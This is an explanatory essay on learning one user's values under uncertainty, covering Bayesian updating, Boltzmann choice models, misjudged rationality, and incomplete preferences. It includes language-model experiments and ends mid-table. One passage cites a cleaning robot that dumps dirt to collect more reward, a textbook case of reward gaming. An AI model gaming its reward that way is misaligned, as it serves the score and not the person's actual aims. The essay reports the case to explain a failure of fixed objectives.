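# Learning a user's values when preferences are uncertain, incomplete and changing

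## What it means to learn someone's values

Value learning is the task of inferring what a person wants from evidence such as their choices, corrections and answers, instead of working from an objective that a designer fixed in advance. The term comes from artificial intelligence research, but economists and philosophers had already spent decades studying how to infer people's preferences from their behavior.

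The task here is to serve one person over time, as a personal assistant would, rather than to combine the preferences of many. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, point out that people who share one robot may act strategically, which makes it harder for the robot to learn what each of them wants. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) illustrates a simpler problem with averaging. If 60% of the people who rate a model's answers prefer them direct and 40% want caveats, a model trained on the average suits the 40% poorly. An assistant with a single user avoids both problems, but that user's preferences may still be uncertain, incomplete or changing.

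### Preferences, utilities and choices

Suppose an assistant orders dinner for Ana from a menu with two dishes, a salad and a burger. It considers two hypotheses about what she values. If she puts health first, the salad is worth 2 to her and the burger 1. If she puts taste first, the burger is worth 2 and the salad 1. Before seeing any of her choices, the assistant assigns a probability of 80% to her putting health first.

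Each pair of numbers is a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the person prefers. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) explains, the sizes of the numbers don't matter if the function only has to reproduce a ranking, and 200 and 1 would work as well as 2 and 1. An assistant that is unsure about Ana needs more than a ranking, because it has to average over its hypotheses, weighted by their probabilities. The salad's average is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.8 and the burger's is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2, so the assistant orders the salad. Suppose instead that the burger is worth 10 to a taste-first Ana. The ranking under each hypothesis is the same as before, but the burger's average rises to 2.8 and the assistant orders the burger instead. The sizes therefore reflect an assumption about how much Ana stands to lose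 if the assistant is wrong about her, which can't be learned just from which dish she ranks higher.

A reward function scores one step at a time, where a step is a state and an action, and the utility of a whole history is the sum of these scores. This makes computation easier, but Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) note in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that a sum of separate scores cannot easily express a wish that stretches over time, such as the wish to keep a promise, unless the description of each state includes the relevant history. To capture Ana's wish not to eat the same thing two nights running, for example, the state has to record last night's dinner.

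One old way to measure what someone values is revealed preference, which means inferring what they want from what they choose. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice, without reference to states of mind. In its simplest form, the method counts one option as at least as good as another if the person ever picks it when the other is available. Critics reply that choices also depend on beliefs. If Ana prefers salad but orders a burger because she wrongly thinks the kitchen has run out of salad, the method still ranks the burger at least as high as the salad.

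Value learning treats Ana's choices as evidence about her values and uses terms from Bayesian statistics. The prior is the probability of a hypothesis before an observation (here, the 80%). The likelihood is the probability of the observed choice if that hypothesis were true. The posterior is the revised probability of the hypothesis, calculated from the prior and the likelihood using Bayes' rule. The system's belief about Ana is the set of probabilities it assigns to the hypotheses.

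### From fixed objectives to learned ones

Designers at first wrote objectives by hand instead of having machines learn them, and the results were often bad in an instructive way. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that people had better be sure of the purpose they put into a machine they cannot easily interrupt. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats his warning alongside a textbook example, in which a vacuum robot rewarded for each act of cleaning up dirt does best by endlessly dumping and cleaning up the same dirt.

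Soares (2015) argues in *The Value Learning Problem* that an objective that mentions only some of the things people care about leaves the rest unconstrained, and a strong optimiser will often push those to extremes. An assistant told to minimise the calories in Ana's dinner would order nothing. Forbidding one bad route to a high score does not help much, because the system then takes the nearest route that nobody thought to forbid.

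Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for behaviour that scores well. Inverse reinforcement learning, as in Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), starts from behaviour assumed to be optimal and recovers the reward function. A reward function is easier to apply to new situations than a copy of the behaviour. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* quotes Ng and Russell's view that the reward function is the most "succinct, robust, and transferable" definition of a task. For example, a list of Ana's past orders is of little use at a Thai restaurant she has never tried, but the fact that she puts health first still applies. The essay *What is ambitious value learning?* makes the more ambitious argument that imitation can at best match the person, while a system that had learned what the person cares about could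 do better than the person would have done alone.

A given behaviour is usually optimal for many reward functions, and early methods used a rule of thumb to pick one. *Learning What to Value* (Dewey, 2011) instead defined "value learners", agents that maximise a utility function they do not know at the outset. Such an agent holds a pool of candidate functions, weights each by its probability given everything observed so far, and acts on the weighted average. The sum that came to 1.8 for Ana's salad is a small example of this. However, someone must tell the agent what counts as evidence about the utility function, and much of the later work tries to meet this requirement.

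Most researchers now study this problem as an assistance game. Alan Fern and colleagues described an early version in 2014, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave the general form in 2016 under the name cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. A human and a robot act in the same environment and receive the same reward. Only the human knows the reward function, so the robot starts with a prior over the possibilities and updates it as it observes the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues raised two objections to plain inverse reinforcement learning. First, a robot that learns from a person's mornings that coffee is desirable should fetch coffee for the person, not seek coffee for itself. The shared reward easily fixes this problem. Second, a person who behaves as if alone does not teach the robot well.

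In their example of the teaching problem, a person and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, where θ lies between 0 and 1 and only the person knows it. The person makes two items, then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52. Someone working alone would make two paperclips, worth 1.04, rather than one of each, worth 1. But a robot that began with every θ equally likely, and assumed the person was working alone, would infer from two paperclips only that θ is above one half. It would then make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If the person instead makes one of each, giving up 0.04, the robot infers that θ is near the middle and makes 50 of each, worth 50, a gain of 3.2.

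So the meaning of an action depends on what the person would have done in other cases, and on whether they were teaching. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) treats this as a distinctive feature of assistance games, because the likelihood the robot needs to interpret an action comes from the human's whole policy, and any one action is a sample from that policy.

For years, researchers could solve only small assistance games, with about ten possible goals or fewer. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help build houses in Minecraft without seeing the plan, which could be any of more than 10^400 houses. A simulated builder working alone completed about 71% of a house with 200 block placements and removals. With the assistant's help, about 80% of the house was completed, and the builder made only 158 placements and removals. Real players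 also needed significantly fewer actions with the assistant, and they rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human. In one game, the assistant built the walls too high, and after the player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

### Four difficulties that are easy to confuse

The Minecraft player has a finished plan, can see it, and keeps it until the game ends. The theory makes the same assumptions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define θ as a set of "static" parameters that the human observes at the start, so the robot only has to learn what they are. The reward can vary with circumstances, but only those the designer has written into the state. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticize reward-based methods in general for treating preferences as static, complete, and independent of context and other people.

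Learning an actual person's preferences can go wrong in four ways. The system may not know a preference the person has, or the person may not have formed one. A preference may also vary with the situation or change over time.

Someone's values are easiest to learn when they already know what they prefer. A host cooking for a new guest does not know whether the guest likes coriander, but the guest does. The host can ask, or look at what is left on the plate, and each meal leaves less doubt. More data helps because the guest has a settled preference to discover.

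Someone renting a first flat may have to choose between a large one an hour from work and a small one nearby, and there may be no fact yet about which they prefer. *The Specification Trap* (2025) distinguishes uncertainty about which utility function a person has from uncertainty about whether they have one at all, and says that assistance games represent only the first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates gaps in preferences that reflection would close in exactly one way, gaps that could close in several ways, and gaps that cannot close at all. The flat-hunter resembles the dinner guest only in the first case, and even then it is the flat-hunter who needs more information, perhaps from a trial commute. An assistant that fits a utility function to the signed lease will get a number for each flat even if the person has no settled preference, because the fitting procedure always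 returns numbers. Asking more questions may not help either, since on one view in psychology, people construct many preferences at the moment someone asks, and the framing of the question affects the answer. It is better for the assistant to represent the preference as unsettled, explain what each flat offers, and leave the decision to the person. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) makes a related theoretical case, starting from an assistance game with one complete utility function and arguing that safety also requires room for incomplete preferences.

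When preferences depend on the situation, a system needs data about the situation as well as the choices. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, a philosopher's account of choice, gives the example of its author having no preference between "a cup of coffee" and "a bottle of beer" when the options are described only in those words. Suppose someone drinks coffee every morning and beer every evening. A system that ignores the time of day infers an even split between the two. It is more confident of that split after a thousand drinks than after ten, but it is still wrong about what the person wants at breakfast. More observations cannot correct this unless they include the time of day.

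Preferences can also change. The Stanford Encyclopedia introduces preference change with a person who tires of a favourite mustard and comes to like another brand better. If that person has used a hundred jars of the old brand and ten of the new, a plain count still favours the old one by ten to one. An assistant can correct for this by giving older evidence less weight, but that would be wrong for the coffee drinker, whose morning choices remain good evidence about mornings however many evenings have passed. Theoretical work has begun to relax the assumption that preferences are fixed. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), for example, studies a repeated game in which the human's private preference can differ from one round to the next. Unlike the other three cases, a changed preference also raises the question of what changed it, since the assistant's own suggestions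 may have contributed.

The last two difficulties could be blamed on poor description of the options, but even then an assistant would have to find out which features of the situation belong in the description and how far last year's record applies today. The economist Kenneth Arrow held that a description of the options should include everything that matters to the chooser. "Coffee at eight in the morning" and "coffee at eight in the evening" are then different options, and someone who wants only the first has one constant preference. George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that habits, fashions and even addictions are compatible with stable tastes, once one allows for changes in prices, incomes and information. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, it is doubtful that this approach works for every case. Changes that come from refining one's tastes or growing up are hard to explain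 this way.

A single dinner choice can have several explanations. Suppose the assistant has ordered Ana several salads, and one Friday she cancels the salad and picks the burger. Perhaps she put taste first all along and the 80% was too high. She may never have settled how much health should count against taste, or she may want burgers on Fridays, with friends, and salads otherwise. Her tastes may have shifted since the spring. Or she may have pressed the wrong button. If she wants burgers only on Fridays, the assistant should order salad on Monday. If her tastes have shifted, it should order the burger, and if she is unsettled, it might do best to show her the menu. The first explanation, that the assistant misjudged a preference Ana had all along, is the simplest to handle because it requires only a prior, a likelihood and an allowance for slips.

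## Building a probabilistic belief about preferences

If Ana had a settled preference and the assistant misjudged it, Bayesian updating can correct the mistake. The designer chooses a set of hypotheses about what she values, assigns each a prior probability, and picks a choice model, which gives the probability of each choice under each hypothesis. Bayes' rule then determines how much each dinner she chooses changes the probabilities of the hypotheses. The arithmetic is easy, and most failures come from the hypotheses, priors or choice model the designer started with.

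### Choosing hypotheses and a prior

Two hypotheses are enough for two dishes, but for larger problems designers usually describe each option by a few features and treat each hypothesis as a set of weights on those features. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) did this for an assistant that recommends flights in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They described each flight by its departure time, duration, number of stops and price. A user has a weight for each feature, from −1 (strongly prefers low values) to 1 (strongly prefers high values) in steps of 0.5, with 0 meaning no preference. A flight's utility is the sum of its feature values, each multiplied by the user's weight for that feature.

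Qiu and colleagues allowed five possible values for each of four weights, which makes 625 combinations. They dropped the one in which the user cares about none of the features, leaving 624 hypotheses, few enough for a computer to update exactly. Eight features would give 390,624. If the weights can take any value, the program has to approximate its belief. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) describes a film recommender that does this with a bell curve for each of eight weights.

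The weights apply to new flights, but the assistant can't learn that a user avoids a particular airline, however much data it has, if the airline isn't one of the features.

The prior can treat all hypotheses as equally likely, as Qiu and colleagues did, or it can reflect what people generally want. Most of the people they recruited to choose flights wanted cheap ones. Gemma 2 9B, a small language model from Google with no special training for the task, picked the right flight 37% of the time across all 624 simulated users, but about 60% of the time for those whose preferences matched ones that real participants had stated. It also did worse the further a user's preferences were from the model's own prior. So a prior based on the typical person helps with most people but makes an unusual person's preferences harder to learn. Giving a hypothesis a prior of exactly zero is worse, because Bayes'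 rule multiplies by the prior, so nothing Ana orders can raise that hypothesis's probability.

### From values to choices

Someone who puts health first will still order a burger now and then, so the choice model has to allow for it. The usual one is the Boltzmann model, which makes the probability of a choice proportional to exp(β × utility):

P(choice) = exp(β × utility of that choice) ÷ the sum of exp(β × utility) over all the options

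Here exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x, and β is the rationality parameter. At β = 0 every option is equally likely, whatever it is worth to the person. As β grows, the best option takes nearly all the probability. With only two options, A and B, the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A over B) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−β × (utility of A − utility of B)))

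For a given β, the probability of choosing each of two options depends only on the difference in their utility. Slips are common when the options are almost equally good and rare when one is much better. Ana's dishes differ in utility by 1 under either hypothesis, so with β = 1 she chooses the burger with probability 1 ÷ (1 + e) = 0.269 if she puts health first and 0.731 if she puts taste first.

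Because β multiplies the utilities, we can't infer the two separately from Ana's choices. If the salad were worth 4 to her and the burger 2, with β = 0.5, she would order each dish as often as before. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that nobody can estimate β from choices without a known reward function to calibrate against. Researchers often set β to 1, which assumes a scale for the utilities.

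Duplicate options are also known to distort the Boltzmann model's predictions. If the menu lists the same burger twice under different names, the predicted probability that a health-first Ana orders a burger rises from 0.269 to 0.424, though her preferences haven't changed. An assistant that reads long menus should merge near-duplicates before it infers preferences from her choices.

The same formula covers evidence other than orders. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) treats many kinds of feedback as Boltzmann choices from a set of options that may be only implicit. When Ana cancels a salad, for example, she chooses cancelling over letting the order stand. Each kind of feedback may need its own β, since it is easier to tap "cancel" by accident than to type a complaint by accident.

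A simpler alternative gives every answer the same chance of being wrong, however much better one option is than the other. *Interactive Preference Elicitation under Noisy Preference Models* (Escamocher, Pourkhajouei and colleagues, 2024) uses this model but avoids most of the probability calculations. For each candidate set of weights, the method counts how many of the person's answers would be mistakes if those weights were correct, and it keeps every candidate whose count is close to the lowest. It needs no prior and runs faster than a full Bayesian method. Bayes' rule would rank the candidates in the same order if they all started out equally likely and errors were less common than correct answers.

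The survey also describes a combination of the two models, in which the person follows the Boltzmann model 90% of the time and otherwise picks at random. With two dishes, the probability of choosing either one then stays between 0.05 and 0.95, so a single dinner can shift the odds between the hypotheses by at most a factor of 19, however large β is.

### Three burgers

Suppose Ana orders a burger. Bayes' rule gives the new probability that she puts health first:

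P(health first | burger) = P(burger | health first) × P(health first) ÷ P(burger)

The numerator is 0.269 × 0.80 = 0.215. The denominator is the overall probability of a burger across both hypotheses, 0.269 × 0.80 + 0.731 × 0.20 = 0.361. Dividing gives a posterior of 0.595, which becomes the prior for the next dinner. A second burger lowers it to 0.351, and a third lowers it to 0.166.

With these utilities, the assistant should order the salad whenever the probability of "health first" is above one half. It still orders salad after the user has ordered one burger, but switches after two.

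The assistant starts with odds of 4 to 1 in favour of health first. Each burger divides the odds by exp(β), which is 2.718 when β = 1, and each salad multiplies them by the same amount. The belief depends only on how many more burgers than salads Ana has ordered. The sequence of meals doesn't matter, which is reasonable if her preferences are fixed but a drawback if they change. The table shows the probability of health first for three values of β.

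| Assumed β | Start | One burger | Two burgers | Three burgers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.757 | 0.708 | 0.654 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.595 | 0.351 | 0.166 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.166 | 0.010 | 0.0005 |

An assistant that assumes β = 3 learns as much from one burger as one that assumes β = 1 learns from three. With β = 0.25, Ana would have to order six consecutive burgers before the assistant switched. Ana is the same in every row, so the differences in learning speed come entirely from how reliable the designer assumed her to be.

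### When β is wrong

Suppose Ana puts health first and her true β is 1, so she orders a burger on 27% of evenings. If the assistant assumes β = 3, there is a 27% chance that after the first dinner it will be 83% confident that she puts taste first. It will probably recover over many dinners, because her salads will outnumber her burgers, but by then it may have ordered several wrong meals. Even once it is sure that she puts health first, it will expect a burger on only about 5% of evenings. If the assistant's belief swings on single events and choices it predicted would be rare keep happening, this suggests that β is too high. If β is too low, the belief hardly moves and the forecasts stay near 50% even while the person chooses the same thing night after night.

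The extreme case is to assume that the person never makes a mistake. A single burger then permanently rules out the possibility that they put health first. Escamocher and colleagues warn that one wrong answer can exclude the person's true preferences in this way. Qiu and colleagues built their exact program, the Bayesian Assistant, on this assumption, which was correct for their simulated users. In *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) later tested it on less reliable users. It picked the right flight 81% of the time when all the user's choices were error-free, 68% when one choice was random and 42% when three were, compared with 33% for guessing.

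*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) compared the harm from overestimating β with the harm from underestimating it. In its simulations, people moved around a grid of coloured squares, where the colours determined the rewards, and a robot inferred the rewards from five pieces of feedback. One version of the robot always assumed β = 1. Another first estimated β by watching the person pursue goals that the robot already knew. When the simulated people were erratic, the robot that estimated β did much better, and almost as well as one given the true value. When they were more reliable than β = 1 implies, assuming β = 1 did little harm.

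The asymmetry comes from how the assumed β affects the probability of a mistake. If a person never errs, the true reward function is always among those that fit the feedback best, whatever β the robot assumes. If the person does err, the probability of that error under the true reward function falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. If Ana puts health first, for example, the probability that she chooses a burger is 0.269 at β = 1, 0.047 at β = 3 and 0.007 at β = 5. A robot that assumes a high β therefore treats a single burger as strong evidence against the true reward function.

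Ghosal and colleagues conclude that a designer who can't estimate β should guess low. That is sensible advice for a robot that only watches, but a low guess slows learning. If Ana puts taste first, the assistant with β = 0.25 will still order salads after she has chosen five burgers. A low guess can also do real damage when the system uses β to choose its questions, because the system will undervalue the answers the person would give most reliably.

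Estimating β is harder outside a simulation. Ghosal and colleagues had seven volunteers steer through the grid with deliberately slippery controls and also compare pairs of routes. Fitting β helped with the steering, where people made many mistakes, but made little difference to the comparisons, which they answered almost perfectly. However, the procedure depends on giving people a goal and assuming they pursue it. An assistant could ask Ana to order as if she were on a diet, but she may make different mistakes in that exercise than when she is hungry and ordering for real.

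Some errors aren't random, and no β describes them well. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of a simulated person who can see only a few steps ahead and heads for a nearby reward because a larger one is out of view. A robot that assumes Boltzmann choices infers that the nearby reward is worth almost as much as the larger one. In these simulations, using the wrong kind of choice model did far more harm than the irrationality. Ghosal and colleagues are more optimistic, since fitting β improved their results for short-sighted people, though not for people who overrate the chance of good outcomes. The two results are fairly compatible, because *Human irrationality* used a fixed β of 10, which allows for few mistakes, and Ghosal and colleagues found that a robot with a fitted β still often did much worse than one that knew the exact bias.

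### When no hypothesis is right

A worse problem arises when none of the assistant's hypotheses is true. Suppose Ana doesn't care much about health or taste and orders whatever is on special, which over 100 evenings is the burger 60 times and the salad 40 times. With β = 1, the 20 extra burgers make the assistant divide its starting odds that she puts health first by exp(20), and the probability falls below one in 100 million. The assistant is now almost certain that she puts taste first, but an order based on that belief would have been wrong on 40 of the 100 evenings.

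This certainty follows correctly from Bayes' rule, because the posterior only compares the listed hypotheses with each other, and "taste first" explains 60 burgers much better than "health first". It doesn't measure whether "taste first" explains them well. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes the same failure in a household robot. A person keeps pushing the robot's arm down so that it carries cups close to the table, but none of the robot's hypotheses includes height above the table, so it interprets each push as evidence about something else.

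Their remedy is to have the robot infer β along with the person's preferences, updating a joint belief over both with each new observation. The inferred β is high under a hypothesis that explains the person's behaviour, so a β that is low under every hypothesis, making the person look erratic under all of them, suggests that the robot hasn't considered the right one. In Ana's case, the best-fitting β is about 0.4 under taste first and 0 under health first. Her 100 dinners are about 56 times more probable under taste first with β = 0.4 than with β = 1. Bobu and colleagues use the inferred β to decide how strongly the robot should respond to the person's input.

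A low β is a limited warning, however. It does not show what the hypotheses are missing, and it could just as well mean that Ana is careless. It also leaves the assistant falsely certain. Even at β = 0.4, the assistant is 99.9% sure that she puts taste first. In other cases, the warning may not appear at all. If the burger had been on special every night, Ana would have ordered 100 burgers, the taste-first hypothesis would have fitted perfectly with a high β, and the assistant would have had no reason to doubt it until the first evening with a cheap salad. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and expect it to grow as the set of hypotheses gets richer, because a richer set can explain almost any single action. They think the only solution is to collect many varied observations, since eventually no wrong hypothesis will explain them all. For Ana, that means observing evenings when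 the cheapest dish is not the tastiest.

The system could instead add hypotheses, but a longer list may still omit the person's actual preferences, and rebuilding the list after every surprise risks overfitting to the person's most recent behavior.

### How well language models do it

Most assistants today are built on language models, which don't contain an explicit list of hypotheses or code for Bayes' rule. Qiu and colleagues tested whether such models behave as if they did. In each of five rounds, the assistant saw three flights, recommended one, and then learned which one the simulated user preferred. After every round, the researchers measured how often the assistant picked the user's favourite flight in 100 new sets of three.

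They also trained two versions of each of three small models further. One version learned from conversations in which the assistant always gave the correct answer, and the other from conversations with the Bayesian Assistant, which was often wrong, especially in early rounds. The table gives the percentage of correct recommendations.

| Assistant | After round 1 | After round 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, no extra training | 37 | 37 |
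| Llama 3 8B, no extra training | 36 | 38 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, no extra training | 37 | 37 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40 | 42 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45 | 51 |
| Llama 3 70B | 45 | 58 |
| Human volunteers | 39 | 47 |
| Gemma, trained on correct answers | 50 | 61 |
| Llama 8B, trained on correct answers | 48 | 62 |
| Qwen, trained on correct answers | 43 | 53 |
| Gemma, trained on the Bayesian Assistant | 57 | 76 |
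| Llama 8B, trained on the Bayesian Assistant | 57 | 75 |
| Qwen, trained on the Bayesian Assistant | 55 | 68 |
| Bayesian Assistant | 58 | 81 |

Without extra training, most of the models learned almost nothing after the first round. Giving Gemma 30 rounds instead of five didn't help, and neither did telling it to reason step by step. Google Research's summary for general readers, *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, explains that these models often fall back on a simple rule, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option.

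The Bayesian Assistant makes mistakes, yet it works better as a teacher than one that is always right. A likely reason is that the correct answer in round one depends on preferences the user hasn't yet revealed, so it can't show a model how to get from evidence to a recommendation. The Bayesian Assistant's guesses, by contrast, are always reasonable given the evidence so far. Mistakes alone don't help. When Qiu and colleagues trained Gemma on correct answers with random errors mixed in, it reached only 45% accuracy.

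The skill carried over to other tasks. After training on simulated flight bookings, Gemma's accuracy rose from 37% to 66% on hotel recommendations and from 54% to 73% on an online shop with real products. Training directly on the shop gave 84% accuracy there.

Real people were harder to predict. Qiu and colleagues asked 500 volunteers to state their flight preferences and then choose flights that fit them. The choices matched the stated preferences only about 60% of the time. The language models that had learned from the Bayesian Assistant did better with these volunteers than the Bayesian Assistant itself, which treats every choice as error-free. That assumption sets β too high, even for people who are trying to be consistent. The mismatch probably overstates how carelessly the volunteers chose, though, since some may have chosen what they wanted but described it badly.

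All these models are several generations old. Qiu and colleagues leave open whether the training would help as much with larger models or with models that reason in words before they answer.

A model could make good recommendations without holding anything like a belief, so Tsvilodub and colleagues examined the internal activity of the trained versions of Gemma. They first confirmed that the version trained on the Bayesian Assistant agreed with it more often (84% of the time) than the version trained on correct answers did (69%). They then trained simple linear readouts, called probes, to recover the Bayesian Assistant's belief from each version's internal activity. The probes recovered the belief from both versions, but did so better from the one trained on the Bayesian Assistant.

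A network can contain information without using it, so the researchers also tested whether changing the model's internal belief changed its recommendations. They averaged the model's internal activity over 500 conversations that pointed strongly to one preference, such as a liking for cheap flights, and blended that average into its activity during a new conversation. If the model relies on its belief, its recommendation should change exactly when the Bayesian Assistant's would after the same change of belief. The Bayesian-trained model scored 0.77 on this test, where 1 is perfect, and the model trained on correct answers scored 0.52, close to chance. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect, so the effect came from the content of the inserted belief.

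Finally, Tsvilodub and colleagues calculated the best flight directly from the beliefs they had read out of each model. For the Bayesian-trained model, this raised agreement with the Bayesian Assistant only from 84% to 86%. The model was already using nearly all of the information in its beliefs, and its remaining errors came mostly from inaccurate beliefs. For the other model, agreement rose from 69% to 78%, so it had information about the user that it wasn't using. Both results come from one well-defined task and depend on linear probes, which may miss part of what a model represents.

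Both trained models also strongly favoured the flight they chose, giving it average probabilities of 0.74 and 0.72. A Boltzmann version of the Bayesian Assistant with β = 1 gave its own choice an average of 0.46, and the researchers had to raise β to about 4 to match the models. This β sets how strongly the assistant favours its best option, not how reliable the user is. Strongly favouring the best option can be reasonable, so it is more informative to check whether a model is less confident in the same cases as the Bayesian Assistant. The correlation in confidence was 0.61 for the Bayesian-trained model and 0.30 for the other.

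Models without this training can update too little or too much on evidence. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. In the simplest test, a model saw 100 flips of a biased coin, one at a time, and gave the probability of heads on the next flip. After 75 heads in 100 flips, for example, the correct answer from an even prior is about 0.75. Smaller models often stayed too close to 0.5, while larger ones frequently overshot towards 0 or 1. The smaller models behaved like the β = 0.25 row in the table of Ana's dinners, and the larger ones like the β = 3 row.

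In a test closer to learning someone's tastes, the model read 50 film ratings from one user, inferred which of four types the user belonged to, and predicted the user's rating of a new film. Samanta and colleagues measured how far each answer was from the exact Bayesian answer, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 100. As Llama grew from 3 to 70 billion parameters, the distance fell from 61 to 45 for the user's type but rose from 28 to 53 for the predicted rating. Some gap was inevitable because the Bayesian calculation had somewhat more detailed information about each type, but that doesn't explain why the predictions got worse as the inferences improved. Telling the model which type it had just inferred helped in some cases.

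One response is to have the language model state its belief and let ordinary code calculate the recommendation. Qiu and colleagues asked models to rate the user's preferences on a five-point scale, then calculated the best flight from those ratings. This raised accuracy from 51% to 57% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and from 37% to 48% for untrained Gemma, but lowered it slightly for Qwen. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* builds a similar step into training. Its model learns from a Bayesian teacher to write down its estimates of the user's weights and the resulting utility of each candidate film, then recommends the film with the highest utility. A user who disagrees can see which number to dispute. But the format includes a number for every weight, even those the user has never thought about.

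## Handling preferences the person has not settled

Assigning a number to every weight makes sense only if the person has definite weights. Suppose Ana cares about both health and pleasure but has never worked out how much of one she would give up for the other. She may not have an answer yet when asked to choose between a salad and a stew.

Economists would call her preferences incomplete, meaning that for some pair of options she neither prefers one nor is indifferent between them. Many textbooks make complete preferences part of the definition of a rational person, but this assumption has long had critics. In *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, Aumann (1962) developed a version of the standard theory that doesn't assume completeness, and asked, "Is it rational to force decisions in such cases?"

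### Telling a gap from a tie

If Ana's orders don't show whether she prefers the salad or the stew, she may have a preference that the assistant hasn't learned but that she can state. If she can't state one, she may be indifferent, or the two dishes may be incomparable for her.

A second question helps to separate indifference from incomparability. The assistant asks Ana to choose again with one option slightly improved, say with 50 cents off the salad. If she was indifferent, she will now choose the salad, because it was exactly as good as the stew and is now slightly better. If she couldn't compare the dishes, she still can't choose.

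Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument. *Incommensurable Values*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, says that R. Duncan Luce published a version about preferences in 1958 and credited it to Howard Raiffa. Joseph Raz later gave the example of choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. Neither seems better, and a slightly improved legal career still doesn't seem better than the musical one, so the original two can't have been equally good.

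The improvement must be small but noticeable. Someone who can't taste the difference between two similar stews will also fail to rank them, and adding a pinch of salt to one won't change that. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, by Alessio Benavoli, Alessandro Facchini and Marco Zaffalon, distinguishes real incomparability from this case, in which the person has a single utility function but can't detect differences below some threshold. An improvement of more than twice the threshold always lets that person rank the options, while a conflict between health and pleasure can remain unresolved after a much larger one.

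Philosophers disagree about whether the test reveals incomparability. Some think one option is better, or the two are equal, and the person just doesn't know which. John Broome and others blame vagueness, because "better than" has borderline cases, as "bald" does. *The small improvement argument* (2008) argues that the test can't distinguish incomparability from this kind of vagueness. Ruth Chang holds that the options are comparable but "on a par", a fourth relation distinct from better, worse and equal. An assistant mainly needs to know whether more information would help Ana, as a trial commute might help the flat-hunter. If the trouble is vagueness or parity, more facts about the stew won't produce a ranking.

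People's preferences can have gaps even in simple choices. In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, Nielsen and Rigotti (2022) asked people to compare small gambles, such as one that paid $2 if a dictionary's word of the day was a verb and $14 if it wasn't. Participants could choose a gamble, say they were indifferent, or say they didn't know. The researchers used these answers to predict what each person would choose in a question they never saw, and paid them according to that predicted choice, which gave people a reason not to give answers they were unsure of. In the main sample, 39% of people reported a gap at least once, but they did so in only about 3% of all comparisons. When the gambles were more complex and ambiguous, 76% of people reported a gap.

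Missing information doesn't explain most of these gaps. Among people who felt certain how likely a verb was, 36% still reported a gap, compared with 43% of those who felt unsure. Nielsen and Rigotti conclude that people were mainly unsure how much risk they wanted to take.

*Difficult Decisions* (Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill, 2025) objects that this payment scheme does not strictly reward honesty and can't record a wish to leave the choice to chance. In the paper's experiment, people bet on which of two shapes was larger and could split their bet. Many answers fitted the standard theory, but some did not fit even very permissive models of complete preferences. However, everyone wanted to win the money, so the incompleteness was in people's beliefs about the shapes rather than in their tastes.

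### Many utility functions at once

A single utility function can't represent a gap, because of any two numbers, either one is larger or they are equal. The usual solution is to give the person a set of utility functions, U, and to rank two options only when all of the functions agree:

A is at least as good as B if and only if u(A) ≥ u(B) for every u in U

A set of utility functions can represent incomplete preferences. If some functions in the set give A the higher expected utility and others give it to B, the two are incomparable. *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom* (Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, 2004) showed that, under mild technical conditions, such a set can exactly represent any preferences that satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility apart from completeness.

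Aumann had looked instead for a single function that agrees with the person wherever they have a preference. Dubra and colleagues point out that such a function carries less information, because nobody can tell from it which options the person left unranked. An assistant that stored only Aumann's function would have a ranking of Ana's salad and stew, with no record that she never gave one.

Suppose the assistant gives each of three dishes a score out of ten for health and another for pleasure. Ana's answers suggest that health should count for between 0.4 and 0.7 of the total and pleasure for the rest, but she hasn't settled on anything more precise. This range gives a set of utility functions, one for each possible weight on health.

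| Dish | Health | Pleasure | Total if health counts 0.4 | Total if health counts 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salad | 9 | 3 | 5.4 | 7.2 |
| Burger | 2 | 9 | 6.2 | 4.1 |
| Stew | 6 | 7 | 6.6 | 6.3 |

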